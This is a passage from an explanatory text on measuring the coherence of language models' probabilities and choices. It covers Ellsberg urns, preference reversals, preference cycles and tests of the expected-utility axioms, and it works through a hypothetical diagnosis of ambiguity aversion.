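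A correct calculation needn't lead to better results, though. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb and often did better on the final task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' underlying probabilities were wrong, so applying Bayes' rule to them faithfully preserved the error.

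### Testing choices instead of stated probabilities

De Finetti's theorem applies to a list of prices. Andrews proposes two similar tests for choices, which both work on a finite set of answers. The tests rest on representation theorems, which give the exact conditions under which behaviour fits some underlying probabilities or utilities.

Purchases can reveal incoherent preferences. Suppose an agent has 10 to spend on apples and pears. When apples cost 2 and pears 1, it buys four apples and two pears. When apples cost 1 and pears 2, it buys two apples and four pears. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for 8. If it always wants more fruit, its first purchase shows that it prefers the first basket and its second shows the reverse, so no utility function fits both choices. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat says that some sensible utility function fits a set of purchases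 if and only if they contain no such cycle of any length.

To measure how bad a violation is, the observer shrinks the budgets used in the comparisons until the contradiction disappears. Here the budgets must shrink to 80%, because each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget. The score is therefore 0.8, and the size of the violation is 0.2. In a 2023 experiment that Andrews describes, GPT-3.5's average score was more than 0.997. However, the experiment used only two goods and fairly few budgets, which limited the opportunities for contradictions.

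#### Echenique and Saito's test

Unlike Afriat's test, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito's theorem involves beliefs, because the agent buys tickets that pay 1 in different states of the world. The theorem gives the conditions under which a set of purchases fits a single probability distribution and a single utility function in which each extra unit adds no more utility than the one before.

Suppose a system with a budget of 10 can buy tickets on E at 0.6 and on not-E at 0.4, and it buys 11 on E and 8.5 on not-E. It will have more if E happens, so an extra unit is worth no more to it in that case than if E doesn't happen. At these prices, it would therefore buy more tickets on E than on not-E only if its credence in E was at least 0.6, however risk-averse it is.

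Now both tickets cost 0.5 and the budget is 20. The system buys 18 tickets on E and 22 on not-E, which by the same argument implies a credence in E of at most 0.5, so no single credence fits both purchases. They still pass Afriat's test, because the second basket was too expensive for the first budget. Longer chains of comparisons work the same way, and a linear program can check them all.

Andrews's measure of the violation ignores small differences between payoffs. The contradiction depends on 22 counting as more than 18 and 11 as more than 8.5. If payoffs count as different only when the smaller is less than 18/22 (about 82%) of the larger, the contradiction disappears. The score is therefore 0.82 and the violation 0.18.

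Failing this test doesn't show that a system can suffer a sure loss. An agent that dislikes unknown chances may fail it, and so may the farmer who values money more in a drought. Andrews points to related tests that allow for ambiguity aversion, and to a version of Echenique and Saito's theorem in which utility depends on the state. Passing a test based on that version would no longer identify the agent's credence, for the same reason that bets couldn't distinguish the two farmers. When Andrews wrote in August 2026, nobody appeared to have run Echenique and Saito's test on a language model.

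#### Penalties for training

Andrews suggests using all three measures to train models as well as to test them. A program would invent events or budgets, record the model's answers, calculate the size of the violation and penalise the model for it. This requires no human ratings or data on what really happened. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, since there is little reason to expect a weather forecaster and an investor to have the same probabilities.

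Dragonevskiy tried a version of this on small models, with a trader that searched for sure gains while the model learned to prevent them. The gains from bets on statements and their negations fell by a factor of about 100, but half the training runs produced a model with uninformative answers. Andrews's approach allows this outcome because a coherence penalty doesn't determine which coherent probabilities a model should adopt. Adding a second penalty for poor calibration (a mismatch between probabilities and how often events happen) fixed the problem in the small models. A model with 7 billion parameters had near-zero incoherence but was still almost totally confident on most items.

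### Coherent probabilities that are wrong

Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Repairing incoherent prices improves them, but not necessarily by much. Replacing 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 with the nearest coherent prices, 0.433, 0.333 and 0.767, lowers the total squared error by 0.013 whatever happens. If neither A nor B happens, for example, the total falls only from 0.90 to 0.887.

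Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, measured how much error such checks can reveal. They invented 1,000 small worlds in which they could calculate every probability exactly, and asked AI systems for the same probability in two formats. If two answers differ by d, their average error must be at least d/2. This minimum accounted for only 11–52% of the actual average error, depending on the system. The two answers shared the rest of the error, so comparing them could not detect it.

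Kev, an open model that assigns probabilities to listed options, was more accurate overall than Jev when asked for a full distribution, but less coherent. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 1 by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.09 for Jev. In the stock forecasts, though, more coherent models were usually more accurate, so an observer can't assume either pattern will hold for a new task.

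Contradictions matter most when they change a decision. In one of Chen and Li's worlds, the true probability of an event was 0.694. Jev gave the event a probability of 0.84 when asked a yes-or-no question and 0.97 when asked to choose between two options. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and deferring carries a loss of 0.10. A program that acts on Jev's probabilities would then defer after the first question and answer "yes" after the second, and answering "yes" has an expected loss of 0.306. The question format changed the action in 32.8% of Jev's valid pairs.

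The converse doesn't hold, because coherent numbers may play no part in a model's decisions. A program could adjust any model's stated probabilities to the nearest coherent list before showing them to a user. The linear program would then find no sure loss, but the model's decisions would stay the same. A model that sees all the questions together could also adjust its own answers until they add up. An observer therefore has to test a model's choices separately, even when its prices are coherent.

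## Finding the cause of an incoherent pattern of choice

When a system's choices fit no single credence and utility function, an observer can't tell why from the conflict alone. The system might dislike unknown chances, have no ranking of the options, pick whichever option comes first or misread the question. The observer can separate these explanations by finding a new query for which they predict different answers.

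### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and every bet pays the same prize. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

No single credence fits both preferences. Let b be the agent's credence in black, so that its credence in yellow is 2/3 − b. Preferring red to black requires b to be less than 1/3. The bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 and the bet on "red or yellow" with probability 1 − b, so preferring "black or yellow" requires b to be greater than 1/3. The agent's utility function can't explain the conflict, because every bet pays the prize or nothing. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ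 only in what they pay if the ball is yellow, and within each pair both bets pay the same in that case.

Suppose an agent's credal set allows any number of black balls from 0 to 60. If the agent follows maximin, judging each bet by its worst case over that set, it makes both choices.

| Bet | Possible number of winning balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 30 |
| Black | 0–60 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 60 |
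| Red or yellow | 30–90 | 30 |

The agent prefers red because 30 is more than 0, and "black or yellow" because 60 is more than 30. A narrower set produces the same preferences if it allows both fewer and more than 30 black balls. With a range of 20–40 black balls, the agent still has both preferences because 30 is more than 20 and 60 is more than 50.

#### A firm preference or a default

An agent might make Ellsberg's choices without preferring either bet in either pair. If its credence in black is exactly one third, it is indifferent within each pair. If it has a range of credences and no rule for choosing with them, it is undecided. In both cases, it may choose by a default, such as taking the option listed first.

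Removing two red balls from the urn helps distinguish these agents. An agent that was indifferent because it expected 30 black balls will now bet on black, since only 28 balls are red. A maximin agent with a range of 20–40 black balls will keep betting on red until fewer than 20 red balls are left. An undecided agent still has no preference and no firm reason to stay with red, so this small advantage for black may change its bet. Reversing the order of the options may also change it.

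A default that always favours known chances would survive both changes. Isaac Levi read Ellsberg's choices in a similar way. On his view, the agent doesn't prefer red to black, because red is the better bet under some distributions in its credal set and black is better under others. It still has to choose, so it turns to a secondary consideration such as the worst case. The independence axiom, which resembles the sure-thing principle, restricts preferences, so a choice that doesn't express a preference need not violate it. Instead, the agent lacks a complete ranking of its options.

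Levi's agent and the maximin agent make the same choices from Ellsberg's pairs, but a menu of three options can distinguish them. Suppose the urn has 28 red balls and 60 that are each black or yellow, and the agent may bet on any of the three colors. Under any distribution, the expected numbers of black and yellow balls add up to 60, so at least one of them is 30 or more, and red is never the best bet. Levi's agent uses the worst case only to choose among options that are best under some distribution, so it must bet on black or yellow, while the maximin agent bets on red.

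#### Urns and language models

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used a two-urn version of the problem. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. In a single prompt, they asked each model which urn it would draw from to win $20 on red, and then which to win $20 on black. They collected 100 responses each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2023 or 2024. In every response, the model chose the urn with the known mix for both colours.

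Ambiguity aversion predicts this pattern, but a model with a credence of exactly 0.5 in each colour would be indifferent between the urns and might also choose the known one both times. The prompt listed the known urn first in both questions, so a slight preference for the first option would be enough to produce it. Offering $21 on the unknown urn would test for indifference, and reversing the order would test for position bias.

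Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) randomised the order of the options in *Sparks of Rationality*. They tested small open models, including Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 7B. The known urn had 25 red and 25 black balls, the unknown urn had 50 balls, and in the sample prompt a red ball won $30. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. The instruction-tuned version of Olmo mostly chose by the order of the options, which made it look neutral between the urns. Qwen3-8B's choices were erratic and varied a lot depending on whether it reasoned first.

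Position bias can't explain choices that stay the same when the order of the options changes. But a bet on red alone can't establish ambiguity aversion, because a model that expects fewer than 25 red balls in the unknown urn would also choose the known urn. The near-perfect rates don't show a strong preference either, because Tak and colleagues used a temperature of zero, at which even a slight preference decides every answer.

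Each experiment partly fills the other's gaps, but they used different models, and neither added a bonus to the unknown urn. The models may also have been repeating an answer from their training data, since Ellsberg's problem appears in many textbooks. An observer could test for this by telling a model that at least 55 of the 100 balls in the unknown urn are red, then offering it a bet on red from either urn. Every credence consistent with this information favours the unknown urn, and so does maximin. A model that still chooses the known urn, with its 50 red balls, is probably repeating the textbook answer without working out the chances.

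### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Suppose a system is offered a choice between an 80% chance of winning 30 and a 20% chance of winning 135, and it chooses the safer bet. When asked in separate conversations what it would sell each bet for, it says 24 for the safer bet and 27 for the long shot. Its choice implies that the safer bet is worth more to it, but its prices imply the opposite. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported such preference reversals in people in 1971.

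A 2026 experiment, published as a forum post with a draft paper, tested for the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of bets, each with a safer bet and a long shot, and some pairs had nearly equal expected payoffs. The experimenter asked each model which bet it preferred and what price it would sell each one for, putting each question in a separate conversation. The models answered each question ten times at their lowest reasoning setting and ten times at their highest.

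The inconsistency rate is the chance that a randomly drawn choice disagrees with a randomly drawn pair of prices. If c is the share of choices that favour the safer bet and v is the share of price pairs that do, the rate is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

For example, with c = 0.9 and v = 0.4, the rate is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. The table gives the averages over the four models for the main prompt format.

| Measure | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
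|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chooses the safer bet, prices the long shot higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chooses the long shot, prices the safer bet higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lowest rate possible with these answers | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Random answers would disagree about half the time, so the 48.4% proves little by itself. But random disagreements would go equally often in each direction, and about four fifths of the observed ones went in the direction Lichtenstein and Slovic found. The last row gives the disagreement that remains when we match choices with prices as favourably as possible. With ten answers per question, a system that answered at random would score about 16% on this measure, well below either figure.

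The models also compared eight pairs in which one bet was plainly better, and their inconsistency rate on these was low. Evidently they could compare bets when the chance and the prize didn't favor different ones. More reasoning reduced the overall inconsistency rate for all four models, most for Claude and least for GPT-5.5.

#### Pricing or indecision

One explanation is that a request for an amount of money may draw more attention to the size of the prize, while a choice may draw more attention to the chance of winning it. Psychologists call this scale compatibility. It would be a problem for an observer who estimates credences from ticket prices. If a model's selling price for the long shot were 35, dividing that by the prize would give a credence of 0.26 in an event that has a probability of 0.20.

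Indecision can produce the same reversal without any conflict among the system's preferences. Suppose a system hasn't settled how much risk to take, and its candidate utility functions range from linear to the square root. With linear utility, the safer bet is worth a sure 24 and the long shot a sure 27. With square-root utility, they are worth 19.2 and 5.4. The two functions rank the bets differently, so the system has no overall ranking and may choose the safer bet because its lowest value across the functions is higher. But it sells a bet only for an amount at least as good as the bet under every function, so it asks at least 24 for the safer bet and 27 for the long shot.

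To decide between these explanations, the observer can ask the system for the most it would pay for each bet. An undecided system should offer 19.2 for the safer bet and 5.4 for the long shot, so its prices would agree with its choice. If naming an amount of money draws the system's attention to the prize, it should still put the higher price on the long shot. The forum experiment collected only selling prices, so its results fit both explanations.

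The models may also have learned the pattern from accounts of the original experiments. As the experimenter suggests, bets that don't resemble the classic ones would help to test this. When two bets have nearly equal expected payoffs, a model may also be close to indifferent between them, so that small biases push its choices and its prices in different directions. If so, raising the long shot's prize by a fifth should be enough to make the model usually choose it.

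#### Selling for less than one would pay

People usually ask for more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Tak and colleagues found the reverse in Qwen3-4B, which stated lower selling prices than buying prices for ordinary objects. They found similar trends in other reasoning models. A trader could exploit a system that acted on such prices by buying an object from it and selling the object back for more.

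Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to state fair prices instead of prices that serve their own interests. In that case, the stated prices aren't the limits of what the model would accept, and the pattern is weak evidence of how it values the object. An observer could test this by offering the model fixed prices to accept or refuse. If it refuses to sell at the price it named, that price wasn't its limit. If it both sells at the low price and buys at the high one, it does accept a sure loss.

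### Cycles of preference

A system that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A has no consistent ranking. In 1969, Amos Tversky designed gambles that can lead people into such cycles. One set runs from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with each step adding 1/24 to the chance and taking 25 cents off the prize. Someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 will choose the larger prize in every neighbouring pair. But the same person may choose the likelier prize when comparing the first and last gambles, because the difference in chance is too large to ignore. An observer who suspects this cause can widen the steps, which should break the cycle.

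Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober's *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) gave Tversky's gambles and two similar sets to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The models saw every pair in both orders and in six formats, and answered with one word or word fragment without reasoning first. Because the answers vary from run to run, any test for cycles has to use the choice probabilities. One such test was weak stochastic transitivity, which requires a model that chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, to choose A over C at least half the time.

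Substantial evidence of a violation appeared in only 11 instances, all from versions fine-tuned for chat. The other versions aren't necessarily more rational, because Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders of the options. A model that always picked the first option would have a choice probability of one half for every pair and would pass the test without comparing any gambles. A useful control would first check that the model reliably chooses a gamble with both a higher chance of winning and a larger prize than the alternative.

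#### Noise around one ranking

Suppose a model has one score for each option, adds independent random noise to each score and picks the option with the higher total. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is larger than either of the other gaps. The model should therefore choose A over C at least as often as it chooses A over B or B over C. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. Noise of this kind can't violate it, although a small sample might show an apparent violation.

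*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this condition on seven open models, including GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared every pair from lists of 50 items, judging which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger or which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

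In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than a single noisy ranking would produce. The choices were still significantly intransitive when Chawla and colleagues repeated the analysis within a single wording and a single order of the options, so differences between prompts can't be the whole explanation. They acknowledge that their method can't rule out noise that affects several comparisons in the same way as the cause.

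#### Several rankings at once

A model may instead follow different consistent rankings on different runs. Suppose it ranks three options, from best to worst, as ABC in a third of runs, BCA in another third and CAB in the rest. It then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each in two thirds of runs. These majority choices form a cycle even though every run follows a consistent ranking. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that voters with consistent rankings can produce a cycle in the same way.

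This explanation has a limit that an observer can check. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If P(A, B) is the share of runs in which the model chooses A over B, a mixture of rankings must therefore satisfy

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

In the example, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the highest value allowed. If the model made each choice in the cycle 80% of the time, the left side would be 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and no mixture of rankings could explain its answers. Song and colleagues used this inequality as their other test of transitivity.

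Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for every task except the jokes, where it needed about three. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five for city populations. Chawla and colleagues inferred the rankings from the totals, though, and have no independent evidence that any single run follows one of them.

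The branching design from the experiments on stated probabilities could provide such evidence. If the model settles on a ranking while it reasons, its answers should be transitive across copies of one conversation, and disagreements should appear between separate conversations.

#### Several beliefs about one fact

Multiple rankings can reflect confusion about particular items rather than different values. Two of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with a combined weight of 41%, placed Denver, the 19th largest American city, third. The ranking with the most weight placed it 41st. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion.

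An observer looking for a single credence in such a model would have the same problem as in the earlier rain example. If in 41% of runs the model had a credence of 0.95 that Denver is larger than Houston, and in the rest it had a credence of 0.05, it would buy a ticket on that claim about 41% of the time at almost every price between those two values. A long flat stretch in the buying curve therefore suggests that the model has several beliefs or reads the question in several ways.

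#### The same outcomes in different words

The wording of a single question can also shift a model's choice. Bini and colleagues first told the models to imagine receiving $1,000 and then choosing between an even chance of winning another $1,000 and a sure $500. In a second scenario, the models imagined receiving $2,000 and chose between an even chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. In both scenarios, the choice is between a final gain of $1,500 for certain and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or $2,000.

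GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure amount in the first scenario and the gamble in the second in all 100 of their responses, as most people do. Llama 3 70B always took the sure amount in both. Noise can't explain reversals this regular. The three models might have been reacting to gains and losses, repeating a famous result, or ignoring the money they received at the start. Stating only the final amounts would make the two scenarios identical. If a model then chose the same option both times, its earlier reversal would have been a response to the wording.

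Asking a model to behave rationally is a less useful test, because a pattern that persists after the request could still be a simple mistake. Across twelve models, telling the model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by about 4 percentage points. For three of those questions, adding a summary of known human errors and a warning to avoid them lowered the share by about 29 points.

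### Tests of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Expected utility for known chances rests on four axioms, and Tak and colleagues wrote a test for each:

- **Completeness.** The model compares two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, in both orders. It may answer "indifferent", but it fails if it calls the options incomparable or changes its choice with the order.
- **Transitivity.** The model compares every pair from a set of three options, and its answers must not form a cycle.
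- **Continuity.** The model chooses between a sure $20 and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, it should switch to the gamble once and stay with it.
- **Independence.** The model compares two options, then compares them again after the researchers mix the same third option into both. If it prefers $30 to $20, it should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 when both pay $10 otherwise.

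Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. The prompts for continuity and independence told the models to maximise their money, so a model that failed those tests had made a mistake about which option paid more. The improvement is therefore not evidence of a change in preferences.

The completeness test does not separate different causes of the same answers. A model that changes its answer with the order of the options may be undecided or may have a position bias. Adding $20 to one option would help distinguish the two, since a model that still follows the order is probably not comparing the amounts. An answer of "Indifferent" can be just as hard to interpret. In one sample response to a choice between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent" because an AI can't receive money, but its final answer was the $30. A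 model that acted on such reasoning would answer "Indifferent" without valuing the two amounts equally. Asking the model to choose for a client would avoid that problem.

The tests are most useful in combination with other patterns. Qwen3-4B complied more with the axioms when it reasoned first, but it still showed substantial ambiguity aversion. Its choices between urns are therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to compare gambles. Reasoning also reduced but did not eliminate preference reversals in the forum experiment. If a pattern disappears when a model reasons, the most likely cause is a slip or a shortcut. If it persists, the cause may be a stable attitude to risk or ambiguity, or an answer the model learned in training.

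### From a pattern to its cause

Each row of the table gives one candidate cause and the result that would support it. Several causes may act at once, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

| Pattern | Candidate cause | Deciding test and supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a known chance of one half over both an event and its opposite | Position bias | Reverse the order: the choice follows the position |
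| | Indifference | Lower the known chance slightly: the system bets on the event |
| | Learned answer | Guarantee the event a higher chance: the system still takes the known chance |
| | Ambiguity aversion | Offer both bets and a known chance just under one half together: the system takes the known chance |
| | Indecision, settled by the worst case | Offer the same three options: the system takes one of the bets |
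| Chooses the safer bet, prices the long shot higher | Noise | Repeat the questions: reversals are equally common in both directions |
| | Attention to the prize when pricing | Ask for buying prices: the long shot is still higher |
| | Indecision about risk | Ask for buying prices: the safer bet is now higher |
| States a selling price below its buying price | A habit of naming fair prices | Make fixed offers: the system refuses to sell at the price it named |
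| Chooses in a cycle | Noise | Collect more answers: the cycle fades |
| | Wording | Use one wording throughout: the cycle disappears |
| | Ignoring small differences | Widen the differences: the cycle disappears |
| | Several rankings | Compare the options in copies of one conversation: the answers are transitive |
| Chooses differently when gains become losses | Wording | State only final amounts: the choice stays the same |

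#### A worked diagnosis

Suppose an observer offers a system a choice between two bets with the same prize. One is a ticket that pays if a software project ships by June, and the other is a wheel that wins with probability 0.5. In this invented example, the system chooses the wheel in 94 of 100 runs. When the ticket instead pays if the project doesn't ship by June, the system chooses the wheel in 96 of 100. A system with a single credence that the project will ship could do this only if that credence were very close to 0.5 and something else settled the choice.

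The observer has used each order of the options in half the runs, and the results are the same in both halves, so position bias isn't the cause. The observer then lowers the wheel's chance to 0.48. A system with a credence of 0.5 should now favour the ticket, whichever side it bets on, but this one takes the wheel in 89 runs against one ticket and 94 against the other, so it isn't indifferent.

Perhaps the system dislikes tickets, or can't tell 0.48 from 0.50. To check, the observer replaces the project with a fair coin and keeps the wheel at 0.48. The system now takes the ticket in 65 of 100 runs, as we would expect from a slightly noisy system that treats a ticket on a coin like any other known chance. Next, the observer offers a ticket on an event whose chance is unknown but at least 0.55, against a wheel at 0.50. The system takes the ticket in 82 runs, so it isn't following a rule of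 always choosing known chances.

The remaining explanations are ambiguity aversion and Levi's reading. To test them, the observer offers three options on one menu: a ticket that wins if the project ships, a ticket that wins if it doesn't, and a wheel with a 0.48 chance of winning. Whatever the system's credence that the project will ship, one of the tickets has at least a 0.5 chance of winning, so the wheel is never the best option. The system takes the wheel in 84 runs. Levi's agent would have taken a ticket, so ambiguity aversion is the more likely cause.

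By varying the chance of winning on the wheel, the observer finds matching probabilities of 0.41 for shipping and 0.39 for not shipping. If the system judges each ticket only by its worst case, its credence in shipping ranges from 0.41 to 0.61. If it gives the worst case a weight of 0.75 and the best case 0.25, the range is instead 0.31 to 0.71. To choose between these ranges, the observer would need to match the tickets to a half-known urn.
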